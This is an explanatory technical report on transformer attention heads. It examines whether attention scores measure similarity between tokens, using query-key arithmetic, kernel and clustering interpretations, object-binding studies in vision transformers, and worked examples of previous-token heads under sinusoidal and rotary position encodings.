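# Induction heads, previous-token heads and the reading of attention as similarity between tokens

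## How an attention score is computed and what "similarity" could mean

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention moves information from one token to another. Each attention layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes how much to read from each earlier token, then copies information from those tokens in those proportions.

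Introductions to attention often explain it as similarity between tokens. A token is said to attend to tokens that resemble it or share a concept with it, so that attention sorts a text into groups of related words. Two well-studied kinds of head fit this explanation badly: previous-token heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one, and induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Whether these heads refute the explanation depends on what "similarity" means, and people use the word for claims of very different strength. Telling those claims apart requires some knowledge of the arithmetic inside a single head.

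### One head, step by step

If each word and the full stop is one token, the text "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt" has five positions. The model has to predict what follows the second "Aunt".

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. GPT-2 small, one of fourteen models that O'Desky (2026) analysed in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, has a residual stream with 768 entries at each position. x_i denotes the vector at position i when it reaches the head. By then it can hold more than the identity of its own token, so the vector at "Sally" may carry a record of "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues avoid the more common word "embedding" partly because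 they believe that part of the residual stream is often reserved for information about other tokens.

The head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies each x_j by a second matrix W_K to get a key. Queries and keys are much shorter than the residual stream, with 64 entries in GPT-2 small. The attention score of position i on position j is the inner product of query and key, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries:

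score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W x_j, where W = W_Q^T W_K.

The model also divides every score by the square root of the number of entries in the key vector, here √64 = 8. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, give numerical stability as the reason. The divisor is the same for every pair of positions, so it can be left out of the formula.

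The causal mask then removes the scores of all later positions, because the model predicts text from left to right and a position may read only from itself and earlier positions. This leaves two scores for "Sally" and all five for the second "Aunt", which comes last.

Softmax turns the remaining scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores of the second "Aunt" on the five positions are 1, 4, 0, 0 and 1. The weights are then about 0.04, 0.88, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. Saying that the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" means only that the weight 0.88 is large.

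Finally, the head multiplies each x_j by a matrix W_V to get a value and averages the values using the weights. It then multiplies the average by a matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at the second "Aunt". Since the weight on "Sally" is 0.88, most of the added information comes from that position.

A large attention weight is poor evidence of resemblance until one has looked at the scores behind it. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all five scores would leave every weight unchanged. A position with a score of zero can get a large weight if the other scores are negative. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) name this competition between positions as a limit of their method. The method explains scores, but explaining why a head attended to one position may also require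 explaining why it did not attend to the others. The weights must also sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads that found no earlier copy of the current token attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

### Why the two projections count as one matrix

The matrices W_Q and W_K affect the weights only through their product W. Multiply every query by some invertible matrix, and every key by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, and all the queries and keys change while every score stays exactly the same. The lengths of the query and key vectors, and the angles between them, are therefore partly an accident of how the model happens to store W. The query-key matrix W is what determines where the head attends. In GPT-2 small it has 768 rows and 768 columns but a rank of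 at most 64, so the score depends on at most 64 independent directions on each side. No one runs a model this way, since multiplying by the full W would be very slow. W is a tool for analysis. (In models with rotary position embeddings, one of several ways in which position enters a score, W in effect changes with the distance between the two tokens.)

In the simplest case, W = u v^T, where u and v are two directions in the residual stream. The score is then (u · x_i)(v · x_j), which is large when the attending position has a large component along u and the other position has a large component along v. If u and v are the same direction, the score is large when both positions have a large component along it, which is a kind of similarity. But u could represent "this token is a country" and v "this token ends in a vowel", so the formula doesn't require the two tokens to be similar. In a trained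 model, W is a sum of such terms, with up to 64 per head in GPT-2 small.

Bandeira and colleagues arrive at the two projections by starting from similarity. They first measure the similarity of two tokens by the plain inner product of their vectors, then by the inner product after applying the same projection matrix to both. They reject the shared projection for language because the resulting measure is symmetric. They argue that "marsupial" is strongly related to "mammal", but "mammal" is only weakly related to "marsupial", since most talk of mammals concerns lions, elephants, whales and so on. Using separate matrices for queries and keys removes the symmetry. The textbook calls the result an "asymmetric notion of similarity", though it is unclear how much this has in common with similarity in the ordinary sense.

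### Where a head looks and what it copies

The query-key matrix determines where a head attends, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two questions are completely separable. They imagine running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because the positions have already been chosen and only copying remains.

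This separation affects what counts as evidence. Kamath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". Earlier work at the company had traced the answer back to the "Sally" token, which means that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues rightly regard this as no explanation, since it doesn't show why the model attended to that token and not to another. The dispute about similarity is about that question, which concerns only the query-key computation.

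Both kinds of head in the dispute are active on this prompt. A previous-token head attends mainly to the position just before the current one, whatever token is there. At "Sally", it attends to "Aunt" and adds the information that the previous token was "Aunt" to the residual stream at that position.

An induction head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. It finds that token using information the previous-token head left there. At the second "Aunt", it attends to "Sally" and raises the probability that the next word is "Sally".

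### Three claims under one word

People mean different things when they say that attention measures similarity, and the literature has no settled names for these meanings. This report uses three labels of its own, listed below from the strongest claim to the weakest. Each claim can be made about one head, most heads or all heads, and a single counterexample refutes only a claim about all heads.

Token-level similarity is the claim that a score is high because the two tokens themselves have the same or related content. A head that attends from "puppy" to an earlier "dog" would fit this claim. The claim would be false for a head that gives high scores to pairs of tokens with unrelated content, whatever the tokens are. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads for this by drawing random tokens from the vocabulary and repeating the resulting sequence three times. The heads still attended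 from each token to the one after its earlier copy, although neighbouring tokens in a random sequence are related only by chance. Repeated random sequences have since become a standard tool. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes a definition of induction heads based entirely on how a head attends, and how it affects the prediction, on repeated random tokens.

Feature-level matching is weaker. It holds that a score is high because query and key carry the same feature, whichever token the feature came from. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that stands for an interpretable property, such as "the previous token was Aunt". The claim is testable because the score formula can be multiplied out. If x_i is a sum of features f with strengths a_f, and x_j is a sum of features g with strengths b_g, then

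score(i, j) = sum over all pairs (f, g) of a_f b_g (f^T W g),

plus terms for whatever the features fail to capture. Kamath and colleagues compute these terms and rank them by size, which shows which pairs of features pushed a score up and which pulled it down. Feature-level matching predicts that the large positive terms pair like with like. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, come close to this view when they write that high scores arise where features in keys and queries align in low-rank subspaces. Two features can align after projection without being about the same thing, however, so theirs is a somewhat weaker statement.

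The word "same" is ambiguous here. "The current token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt" are different directions in the residual stream, but both concern "Aunt", so one could reasonably count them as one property in two roles. However, the claim of feature-level matching becomes trivial if any two features count as the same merely because W joins them, so one must be able to name the shared property without consulting W.

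A head that scores a pair lower because the two positions share a property would refute feature-level matching for that head. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports such a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The researchers also measured cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities were slightly similar, with an average of 0.17. Between the country's query and its own cities' keys the figure was −0.47, and between its query and the keys of foreign cities it was close to zero. The head therefore reverses the sign of a similarity present in the residual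 stream. The finding stands but is limited, because the researchers think it describes only part of what the head does with places.

The formal inner-product reading makes the weakest claim, that a score is an inner product of two projected vectors. No observation could refute this, because it is the definition of a score, and it is as true of the head that avoids a country's own cities as of any other. A table of scores for the positions in a text can follow any rule, and some W will still produce it exactly, as long as the residual stream vectors are linearly independent and the table's rank does not exceed the length of the keys. The reading is still useful as mathematics, since the sum over pairs of features depends on it, but it doesn't distinguish a head that matches related words from one that does the opposite.

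### What grouping adds to matching

People who explain attention as similarity often add that it groups tokens. Sorting things so that each belongs to exactly one group requires a relation that is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if a is related to b, then b is related to a) and transitive (if a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c). Matching need not have any of these properties. For example, a plug matches a socket but does not match itself, and two plugs that fit the same socket do not fit each other.

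For attention scores, reflexivity would mean that a vector scores high with itself. A single shared projection P guarantees at least that this score is never negative, because W is then P^T P and x^T W x is the squared length of Px. A symmetric matrix with this property is positive semidefinite, and a score is an ordinary similarity kernel only if its matrix is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Two separate projections remove the guarantee. O'Desky split W into a symmetric part, (W + W^T)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (W − W^T)/2, for all 9,512 heads of the fourteen models. In every head, the symmetric part had exactly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to x^T W x, so every one of these heads gives some vectors a negative score with themselves, and none is an ordinary similarity kernel.

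The equal number of positive and negative eigenvalues is less damaging than it sounds. O'Desky also proves that it follows from the use of two projections, for all but exceptional choices of the matrices, provided that the keys have at most half as many dimensions as the residual stream vectors. An untrained head would therefore show it too. The effect of training shows in the sizes of the eigenvalues, which can differ even when the numbers are equal. By O'Desky's classification, the positive eigenvalues outweighed the negative ones in 57.4% of heads, the negative ones outweighed the positive in 14.1%, and the rest were near balance.

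Symmetry is a stricter requirement. As *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) notes, the score of i on j equals the score of j on i for all inputs only if the antisymmetric part of W is zero. Real heads are usually only partly symmetric, and to varying degrees. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) defines a measure of symmetry that runs from 1 for a fully symmetric matrix to −1 for a fully antisymmetric one, with large random matrices close to 0. Using a related measure, O'Desky found that between 76% and 99% of the heads in each model were more symmetric than random matrices would be on average, and that some were almost entirely symmetric. This symmetry applies only to the scores, not to the attention weights, because the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. The second "Aunt" can attend to "Sally", but not the other way round.

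Transitivity can fail even when W is symmetric and positive semidefinite. An example is three unit vectors in a plane at 0, 50 and 100 degrees. Neighbouring vectors have an inner product of 0.64, while the outer two have −0.17, so any positive threshold up to 0.64 counts both neighbouring pairs as similar but not the outer pair. A head that matches identical tokens avoids this problem because "is the same token as" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and its groups are the sets of copies. For looser kinds of resemblance, grouping requires the projected vectors to form well-separated clusters, which depends on the text and the earlier layers as well as on W.

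## The case that attention groups tokens sharing a concept

None of the heads that O'Desky analysed is an ordinary similarity kernel, but a head could still group related tokens in practice. Several teams have argued that heads do this, and some have proved it for simplified models. How far their results apply to real heads depends on what they simplified.

### Averaging over similar inputs

An estate agent can estimate the price of a house by averaging recent sale prices, with more weight on houses that resemble the one in question. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and the kernel is the function that measures resemblance. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, pointed out that an attention head does the same arithmetic. Its output at position i is

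output(i) = [sum over j of k(x_i, x_j) v_j] / [sum over j of k(x_i, x_j)], where k(x_i, x_j) = exp(score(i, j) / √d).

Here v_j is the value at position j, and d is the number of entries in a key. The tokens the head can read correspond to the recorded sales, and their values correspond to the prices.

The exponential makes the weights positive, as they have to be in an average. Training did not converge when Tsai and colleagues used the bare score, which can be negative, as the kernel.

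Attention scores match the everyday idea of resemblance more closely if all keys have about the same length. The squared distance between a query q and a key k is |q|² + |k|² − 2 q·k. The term |q|² is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. If |k|² is the same too, a larger inner product means a smaller distance, and the head performs a soft nearest-neighbour search, giving most weight to the keys closest to its query.

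However, queries and keys come from different projections, so a query can lie close to the key of a very different token. Tsai and colleagues note that ordinary attention is asymmetric, so it is not a kernel in the strict sense, and that they use the word more loosely. Describing ordinary attention as kernel smoothing therefore supports only the formal reading, in which similarity means the inner product of a query and a key.

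They also tested whether models need the asymmetry by training some with separate projections for queries and keys and others with one shared projection, which makes the kernel a strict one. One task was translating German into English, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations (higher is better). The other was predicting the next word of Wikipedia text, scored by perplexity (lower is better).

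| Kernel | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (ordinary attention) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Based on distance | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |
| Squared inner product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |

For ordinary attention, sharing the projection lowered BLEU by 0.2 and slightly improved perplexity. Each figure comes from the best of five training runs, so differences this small may be noise. With a shared projection, W is a sum of terms p p^T, each pairing a direction with itself. The experiment gives some support to feature-level matching, because models that can only match like with like did about as well on these two tasks. It doesn't show what heads do without that restriction.

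The restriction also largely leaves out position. In the runs on Wikipedia text, the shared projection applied only to the content of words, while position entered through a separate, asymmetric factor that could still give more weight to particular distances. Tsai and colleagues, however, proposed a design with two symmetric factors, one comparing content and the other positions. It reached 34.71 BLEU, ahead of the three existing designs they compared it with, and a perplexity of 24.28, just behind the best of them. Without any information about position, BLEU fell to 14.47 and perplexity rose to 30.92. These models therefore depend partly on similarity of position, which is not a shared concept in any ordinary sense.

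### Heads as steps of a clustering algorithm

Kernel smoothing describes the output of one head. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered what happens to the vectors when a model repeats this smoothing over many layers. They wanted to speed up large language models by skipping heads that contribute little, and found that they could silence up to 80% of heads for a given input with little change in the model's predictions. To explain this, they hypothesised that each head performs one step of mean-shift clustering.

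Mean-shift clustering replaces every data point with a weighted average of all the points, with the nearest ones weighing most, and then repeats. Points in a dense region drift together until they coincide, and each place where points gather counts as a cluster. An attention head also computes a weighted average, which can be written m(x_i). If the value and output matrices leave vectors unchanged, the head adds this average to the residual stream. After rescaling, the new vector is

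x_i ← normalise(x_i + m(x_i)).

In a small example, three unit vectors lie in a plane at 0, 20 and 90 degrees, each attends to all three, and W is four times the identity matrix. After one step the vectors lie at about 5, 17 and 88 degrees. The gap between the first two shrinks from 20 degrees to 12, while the third stays about as far from them as before. Liu and colleagues write that a head pushes the vectors of different tokens together "if they are already neighbors in a projection space". Different heads have different projection spaces and so form different clusters. Liu and colleagues believe this explains why token vectors cluster as they pass through more layers.

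The argument depends heavily on W. If W is minus four times the identity, the same three vectors end up at about 43, 49 and 48 degrees, so one step erases the groups. Real heads can also reverse a similarity in the residual stream, as the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that avoids a country's own cities does.

The grouping depends just as much on the value matrix. A head could attend to similar tokens and then add something that moves their vectors apart. Liu and colleagues set the value matrix to the identity for their derivation, but each head in a trained model learns its own.

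The illustration from a trained model is also mixed. The model had to continue a sentence about a fruit shipping company that offers "different vehicle options like car and", where the next word should be "truck". Two of the three heads shown concentrated on the words "like" and "shipping", and the third spread its attention fairly evenly. "Shipping" shares a topic with "truck", but "like" doesn't and is probably useful because it introduces a list of examples. The mean-shift argument makes feature-level matching plausible for heads whose W acts as a similarity measure, but it doesn't establish how many heads do.

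Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion (2025), in *Attention-based clustering*, proved a more definite result about a simpler system. Their tokens are random vectors from two clouds whose centres are perpendicular. They draw each token independently, so order carries no information. They train two heads so that the sum of the heads' outputs reproduces each token, without using labels for which cloud a token came from.

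Each head has a single trainable vector μ, used as both the query and key projection, so W = μμ^T. The head uses the tokens themselves as values and raw scores instead of softmax weights. At position i, it sums the tokens x_j, weighted in proportion to (x_i · μ)(μ · x_j). If μ is the centre of one cloud, both factors are large when both tokens come from that cloud. The head then outputs roughly the cloud's average for tokens in that cloud and little for other tokens. By the main theorem, gradient descent moves the two heads' vectors to the two cloud centres, up to sign, which doesn't affect μμ^T.

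The theorem requires a special starting point, at which each head's vector is already perpendicular to the other head's target. From ordinary starting points, each head in the simulations learned a mixture of the two centres. This happens because, when the clouds have no spread, the training loss is lowest for any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of the centres. All such pairs have the same sum of μμ^T and so give the same output. Training finds the plane that contains the clusters, but the loss doesn't favour matching each head to one cluster. Maulen-Soto and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for tokens that activate both heads. The learned vectors then came within about 0.001 of the true centres for well-separated clouds and about 0.1 for heavily overlapping ones.

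They also studied a layer with nothing to train, in which the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. Even when each sequence had clouds with new centres, the layer's outputs approximated those centres. In both settings, attention by token-level similarity is enough to find clusters. But the researchers built the similarity in by using one projection for queries and keys, so their result about what such heads can learn cannot show that heads with separate projections would learn to compare tokens for similarity.

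### Learning concepts from co-occurrence

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, left the two projections free and still obtained heads in which tokens attend to others that share their concept. They had noticed that irrelevant words easily mislead language models. For example, GPT-2 places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but it answers "Chicago" if the prompt first mentions that the tower is not in Chicago. They suspected that models recall facts by association with words in the context, and designed an artificial task to study this.

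In the task, each token stands for a different string of bits, and each bit is a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the token is French or whether it is a capital. Eight bits give 256 tokens. The researchers pick an answer token and fill the context with tokens that resemble it, plus some random tokens as noise. Apart from the noise, a token's chance of appearing falls exponentially with the number of bits in which it differs from the answer. A transformer with a single attention layer then has to predict the answer from the context, where word order doesn't matter.

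Jiang and colleagues prove that a model can solve a basic, noise-free version of the task with W_Q and W_K set to zero. Attention is then spread evenly over the context, and the value matrix maps the average of the context to the answer, so the head does not need to select particular tokens.

Selection becomes useful when the first bit divides the vocabulary into two clusters and every informative token comes from the answer's cluster. Noise can come from either cluster. The last token of the context is always informative, so it is in the answer's cluster. The head can filter out about half of the noise by attending from the last token to others in its cluster.

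The argument that training leads to this grouping is based on how the loss changes with the score the last token gives to some token t. Let α_t be the number of times t occurs in the context, and let p_t be the attention weight on each copy. Raising the score shifts the head's average towards the vector of t, in proportion to α_t p_t. Early in training the weights are all similar, so the size of the shift depends mostly on α_t. Tokens from the same cluster as the last token tend to occur more often in the same context, so their scores usually receive larger updates. These updates are usually upwards, since the tokens also indicate the answer. A higher score then increases p_t, which makes the next update larger still.

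Jiang and colleagues offer the gradient calculation as intuition and do not prove that training always ends this way, but their experiments agree with the calculation. In trained models, average attention was higher within a cluster than across clusters, and the expected pattern also appeared when two bits defined the clusters. The token vectors also reflected the concepts. When the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens, the inner product of two different tokens' vectors fell roughly linearly with the number of bits in which the tokens differed.

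This is the best of the four lines of evidence for token-level similarity, because nothing in the architecture forced the head to prefer related tokens. The evidence is limited, however, because the model has only one layer and no information about word order, so the vector at each position represents only the token there. A head in this model therefore cannot match on "the previous token was Aunt". Jiang and colleagues name induction heads as a notable way in which deeper models differ.

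The other limit is that the gradient raises a token's score because the token is frequent in the context and helps to predict the answer. Resemblance plays no direct part in the increase. Related tokens attend to each other in this task because the researchers designed it so that related tokens appear together and help to predict the answer. By the same reasoning, a head trained on text in which the useful tokens are unlike the current one would learn to attend to unlike tokens.

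### Patches of the same object

Images allow a more direct test of grouping, because people can mark which parts of a picture belong to the same object. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually has no causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other.

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that "attention" is a misnomer for what vision transformers do. They compare it to relaxation labelling, an older technique that gives every location in an image a tentative interpretation and updates it to fit those of compatible neighbours. In a transformer, a patch's vector is its interpretation, and the inner product of query and key measures compatibility. Each layer performs one update, which moves a patch's vector towards those of the patches most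 compatible with it. They argue that this produces groups of patches with similar vectors.

That derivation treats the inner product as a measure of similarity between two representations and does not account for the difference between the query and key projections. On its own, it supports only the formal inner-product reading. In their experiments, Mehrani and Tsotsos showed images of several shapes to models from five families of vision transformer and found that the attention modules grouped the shapes by visual features such as colour. They also tested the models on images with one odd item among many alike. People notice such an item almost at once, but the models generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background. A mechanism that groups by similarity could well behave like this, since the odd item does not resemble the others. For colours and similar features, the findings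 support token-level similarity, because colour is a property of the patch itself.

In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) decomposed the query-key matrices of many models and found that early layers attend more to similar patches than later layers do, especially in models trained to classify images. They point out that attending to dissimilar patches can also help, because it supplies context. For example, a patch of fur may be easier to interpret with information from the grass around it.

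Belonging to the same object is a different relation from looking alike. The handle and the body of a mug may differ in colour and shape, while two identical cars look the same and are still two objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the vectors of two patches carry enough information to tell whether they belong to one object. They froze the vision model and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the vectors x and y of two patches and returns a probability:

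P(same object) = σ(x^T W_1^T W_2 y + b), with W_2 = S W_1.

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, b is a constant, and S is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1 or −1. The probe has the form of an attention score, but the condition on W_2 makes it symmetric. If w_r is row r of W_1, the probe sums terms of the form ±(w_r · x)(w_r · y). Each term compares the two patches along the same direction, w_r. When the sign is negative, agreement along that direction counts against the patches being part of one object.

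In DINOv2-Large, a model trained on unlabelled images, the probe correctly judged whether two patches belonged to the same object for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%, since most pairs come from different objects. A probe that added up a separate reading from each patch did much worse, and so did one that first assigned each patch to an object and then compared the assignments. Accuracy also depended on how the model was trained. It was 84.2% for a model trained on labelled images, 82.9% for CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and only 76.3% for MAE, which learned to fill in missing patches.

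The probe's success means that a head could match patches by object, but the probe is not itself one of the model's heads. To test whether heads do this, Li and colleagues compared the probe's output with actual attention weights in the middle layers and found correlations of 0.163 and 0.201. Squaring these correlations shows that the same-object signal accounts for about 3% to 4% of the variation in those weights. The researchers expected modest correlations because attention has many other functions, but these are too low to support the claim that attention as a whole groups patches by object.

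They then used the probe to isolate the part of each patch's vector that identifies its object, and shuffled those parts among the patches of an image at layer 18. They trained a classifier on the altered vectors to outline the regions of an image, and measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The overlap fell from 44.1% to 39.2% when regions were defined by type of object, and from 35.1% to 28.2% when the classifier had to separate individual objects. The model's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced the part for each patch with the average over its true object, the overlap for individual objects rose to 37.0%.

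So the later layers and the classifier make some use of this part of the vector. The test assumes that the probe cleanly separates information about objects from other information, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They also do not claim to have shown that recognising objects causes the better performance. The results are compatible with attention as feature-level matching, where the shared feature is "belongs to this object". They do not support token-level similarity, because that feature depends on the rest of the image, not just the patch.

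A later study complicates the idea that these patches form groups. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used similar probes and looked only at pairs that do belong to the same object. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the probability that the probe recognised such a pair was 0.74 for patches less than three patch widths apart. For the largest objects it fell to 0.50 at distances of 22 or more. The curves for objects of different sizes nearly coincided, so distance and not size explains most of the decline. Singal describes it by the formula

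P(same | distance d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c,

where λ sets how quickly the signal fades and c is the level at which it stops falling. On a second collection of images, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. CLIP showed a similar decline.

Average accuracy can therefore be high even when the signal is mostly local. Each pair of neighbouring patches along a large object may count as belonging together while the patches at its two ends do not, which violates transitivity. Singal notes that part of the decline is unsurprising because nearby patches tend to look alike.

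The part that does not fade is closer to a shared concept. The probe was worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. A threshold on cosine similarity gave gaps of only 4.8 and 6.0 points. Li and colleagues had seen something similar in a test image with several red cars. The cars had distinct representations in the middle layers of DINOv2 but increasingly formed one group in later layers. The same vectors thus reflect both the concept a token shares with others and the object it belongs to, and when two objects have the same class, the shared concept makes their tokens more similar while the difference in object makes them less so.

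Singal mentions position encodings and the locality of attention as possible causes of the decline with distance, but does not identify the actual cause. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes a method that could help separate such causes. It splits each patch's vector into a part for position and a part for content, then breaks the query-key matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Researchers can then check whether two patches interact because of what they show, where they are, or both.

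## Previous-token heads and matching by position

A previous-token head attends one step back whatever token is there, so there is little doubt that it matches by position rather than content. To do this, it needs information about position and a query-key matrix that shifts the current token's position back by one. By contrast, it is often hard to tell whether two image patches interact because of what they show or where they are.

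### A shift as a rotation

Some transformers add a position vector p_i to the vector of the token at position i before the first layer. In the sinusoidal version, p_i has one pair of entries, (cos θi, sin θi), for each of several frequencies θ. Each pair is a point on the unit circle at angle θi, and moving one position forward rotates it by θ radians, at any position in the text. A single matrix R can therefore rotate all the pairs back by one step, so that p_{i−1} = R p_i for every i.

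Suppose that W ignores the content of tokens and acts on position vectors as cR^T, where c is a positive scale. Then

score(i, j) = p_i^T (cR^T) p_j = c (R p_i)^T p_j = c p_{i−1}^T p_j.

The inner product of two clock hands of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so

score(i, j) = c · sum over θ of cos(θ(i − j − 1)).

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at j = i − 1, because the rotation in W moves the peak from the current position to the one before it. The formula does not depend on the tokens' identities.

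For the five tokens of "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt", with frequencies of 1 and 0.1 radians per token and c = 10, the last token gives these scores:

| Token | Steps back | Cosine, frequency 1 | Cosine, frequency 0.1 | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt (second) | 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 15.4 | 0.9% |
| . | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.0 | 98.1% |
| waved | 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 15.4 | 0.9% |
| Sally | 3 | −0.42 | 0.98 | 5.6 | under 0.1% |
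| Aunt (first) | 4 | −0.99 | 0.96 | −0.3 | under 0.1% |

The head attends to the full stop. The two copies of "Aunt" score 15.4 and −0.3 because they are at different distances from the attending token.

Elhage and colleagues used this argument to explain why a few heads in their one-layer models strongly preferred particular relative positions. One of these heads attended to either the current token or the previous one. The explanation assumes that position vectors are sinusoidal, or that the model learns to make them so. The forum post *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* provides some support for the second possibility. A regular helix turns at a constant rate as it advances, so a step along it is a fixed rotation plus a fixed shift.

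The blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* checks this more directly in a model with only two attention layers. It ran the model on random tokens three times: with position vectors alone, with token vectors alone, and with both. With position vectors alone, the head's scores had nearly the same shape as those in the table. They peaked at the previous token, were about equal at the current token and the one two steps back, and were much lower elsewhere. With token vectors alone, the scores were flat except for a peak at the special token that starts every text.

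The two sources of information also interacted. With position vectors alone, the head put essentially all its weight on the previous token, but with both kinds of vector it divided most of its weight between the previous token and the start token, and gave about 7% to each of the previous token's two neighbours. The flat curve shows that the peak at the previous token comes from position. It doesn't rule out a preference for particular words, because averaging over random tokens would hide one.

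A second head in the same model attends mainly to the token two steps back. With position vectors alone, it gave that token about 59% of its weight, the previous token 28% and the token three steps back 10%. A different rotation in W would produce this pattern, which is more spread out than the first head's.

### The same formula with rotary embeddings

Many recent models, including the Gemma and Llama 3 families, use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys instead of adding position vectors. The model divides each query and key into pairs of entries and gives each pair a frequency θ. It rotates a query pair at position i by the angle θi and a key pair at position j by θj. Position affects their inner product only through the difference between the two angles, so the score depends on relative rather than absolute position.

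Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, gave a recipe for a previous-token head in such a model. Every token has the same query ψ, and every token has the same key, which is ψ turned forward by one step. After the rotary step, the query at position i has turned by θi. The key at position i − 1 has turned by θ(i − 1) and was already θ ahead, so it has also turned by θi in total. The two vectors coincide, and the score is

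score(i, j) = sum over θ of |ψ_θ|² cos(θ(i − j − 1)),

where ψ_θ is the pair of entries in ψ with frequency θ. If each pair has a squared length of 10, the scores are exactly those in the table.

The two models differ only in the source of the positional information. In the sinusoidal model, position is in the residual stream, where W can use it, but the rotary model doesn't need it there. Its projections only have to produce one query and one key that all tokens share, which they can do with a bias or a component common to all residual stream vectors.

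Barbero and colleagues proved that this recipe can bring the weight on the previous token as close to 1 as desired, for texts up to any fixed length. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of weights, and the differences grow with |ψ|². No other position can tie with the previous one, because a whole number of steps at a nonzero rational frequency never adds up to a full turn of 2π. They also proved that, for any nonzero query and any distance, some key makes the score highest at that distance, so the architecture isn't biased towards one step back over seven.

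By contrast, a single head without position encoding cannot be a previous-token head. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a start token followed by the same word twice. The two copies of the word have identical keys, so the second copy must give itself as much weight as it gives the first, and neither can get more than half the attention. They do not extend this result to several heads in sequence, because the causal mask can in principle let earlier layers recover information about position.

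### Why longer texts need more frequencies

The head in the table works well for five tokens but gets worse as the text grows. In a text of eight tokens, the last token gives a score of 17.9 to the token seven steps back. The fast hand is 6 radians past its best position, which is almost a full circle, and the slow hand has not turned far enough to lower the score much. That token gets 10% of the weight, and the previous token's share falls to 88%. At 64 steps back, both hands are close to a whole number of turns from their best positions, so the score is 19.9 and the token gets 87% as much weight as the previous one.

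Adding a third pair with a frequency of 0.01 widens the gap between those two tokens from 0.14 to 2.1, which cuts the distant token's relative weight to about 13%. A larger scale c would also widen the gap, but it would have to be impractically large. With frequency 1 alone, the token 45 steps back nearly ties with the previous token, so c would have to be about 25,000 to give the previous token fifty times as much weight.

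A single slow pair, by contrast, never completes a turn within the text, so distant tokens cannot tie with the previous one, but neighbouring positions look almost alike. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a frequency of π/1,000, separating the previous token from its neighbour by the same factor of fifty would take a scale of about 800,000. Fast pairs separate nearby tokens and slow pairs rule out distant ones that would otherwise tie, much as a clock needs both a minute hand and an hour hand. Gemma 7B has 128 frequencies per head, from 1 down to roughly 1/10,000 radians per token.

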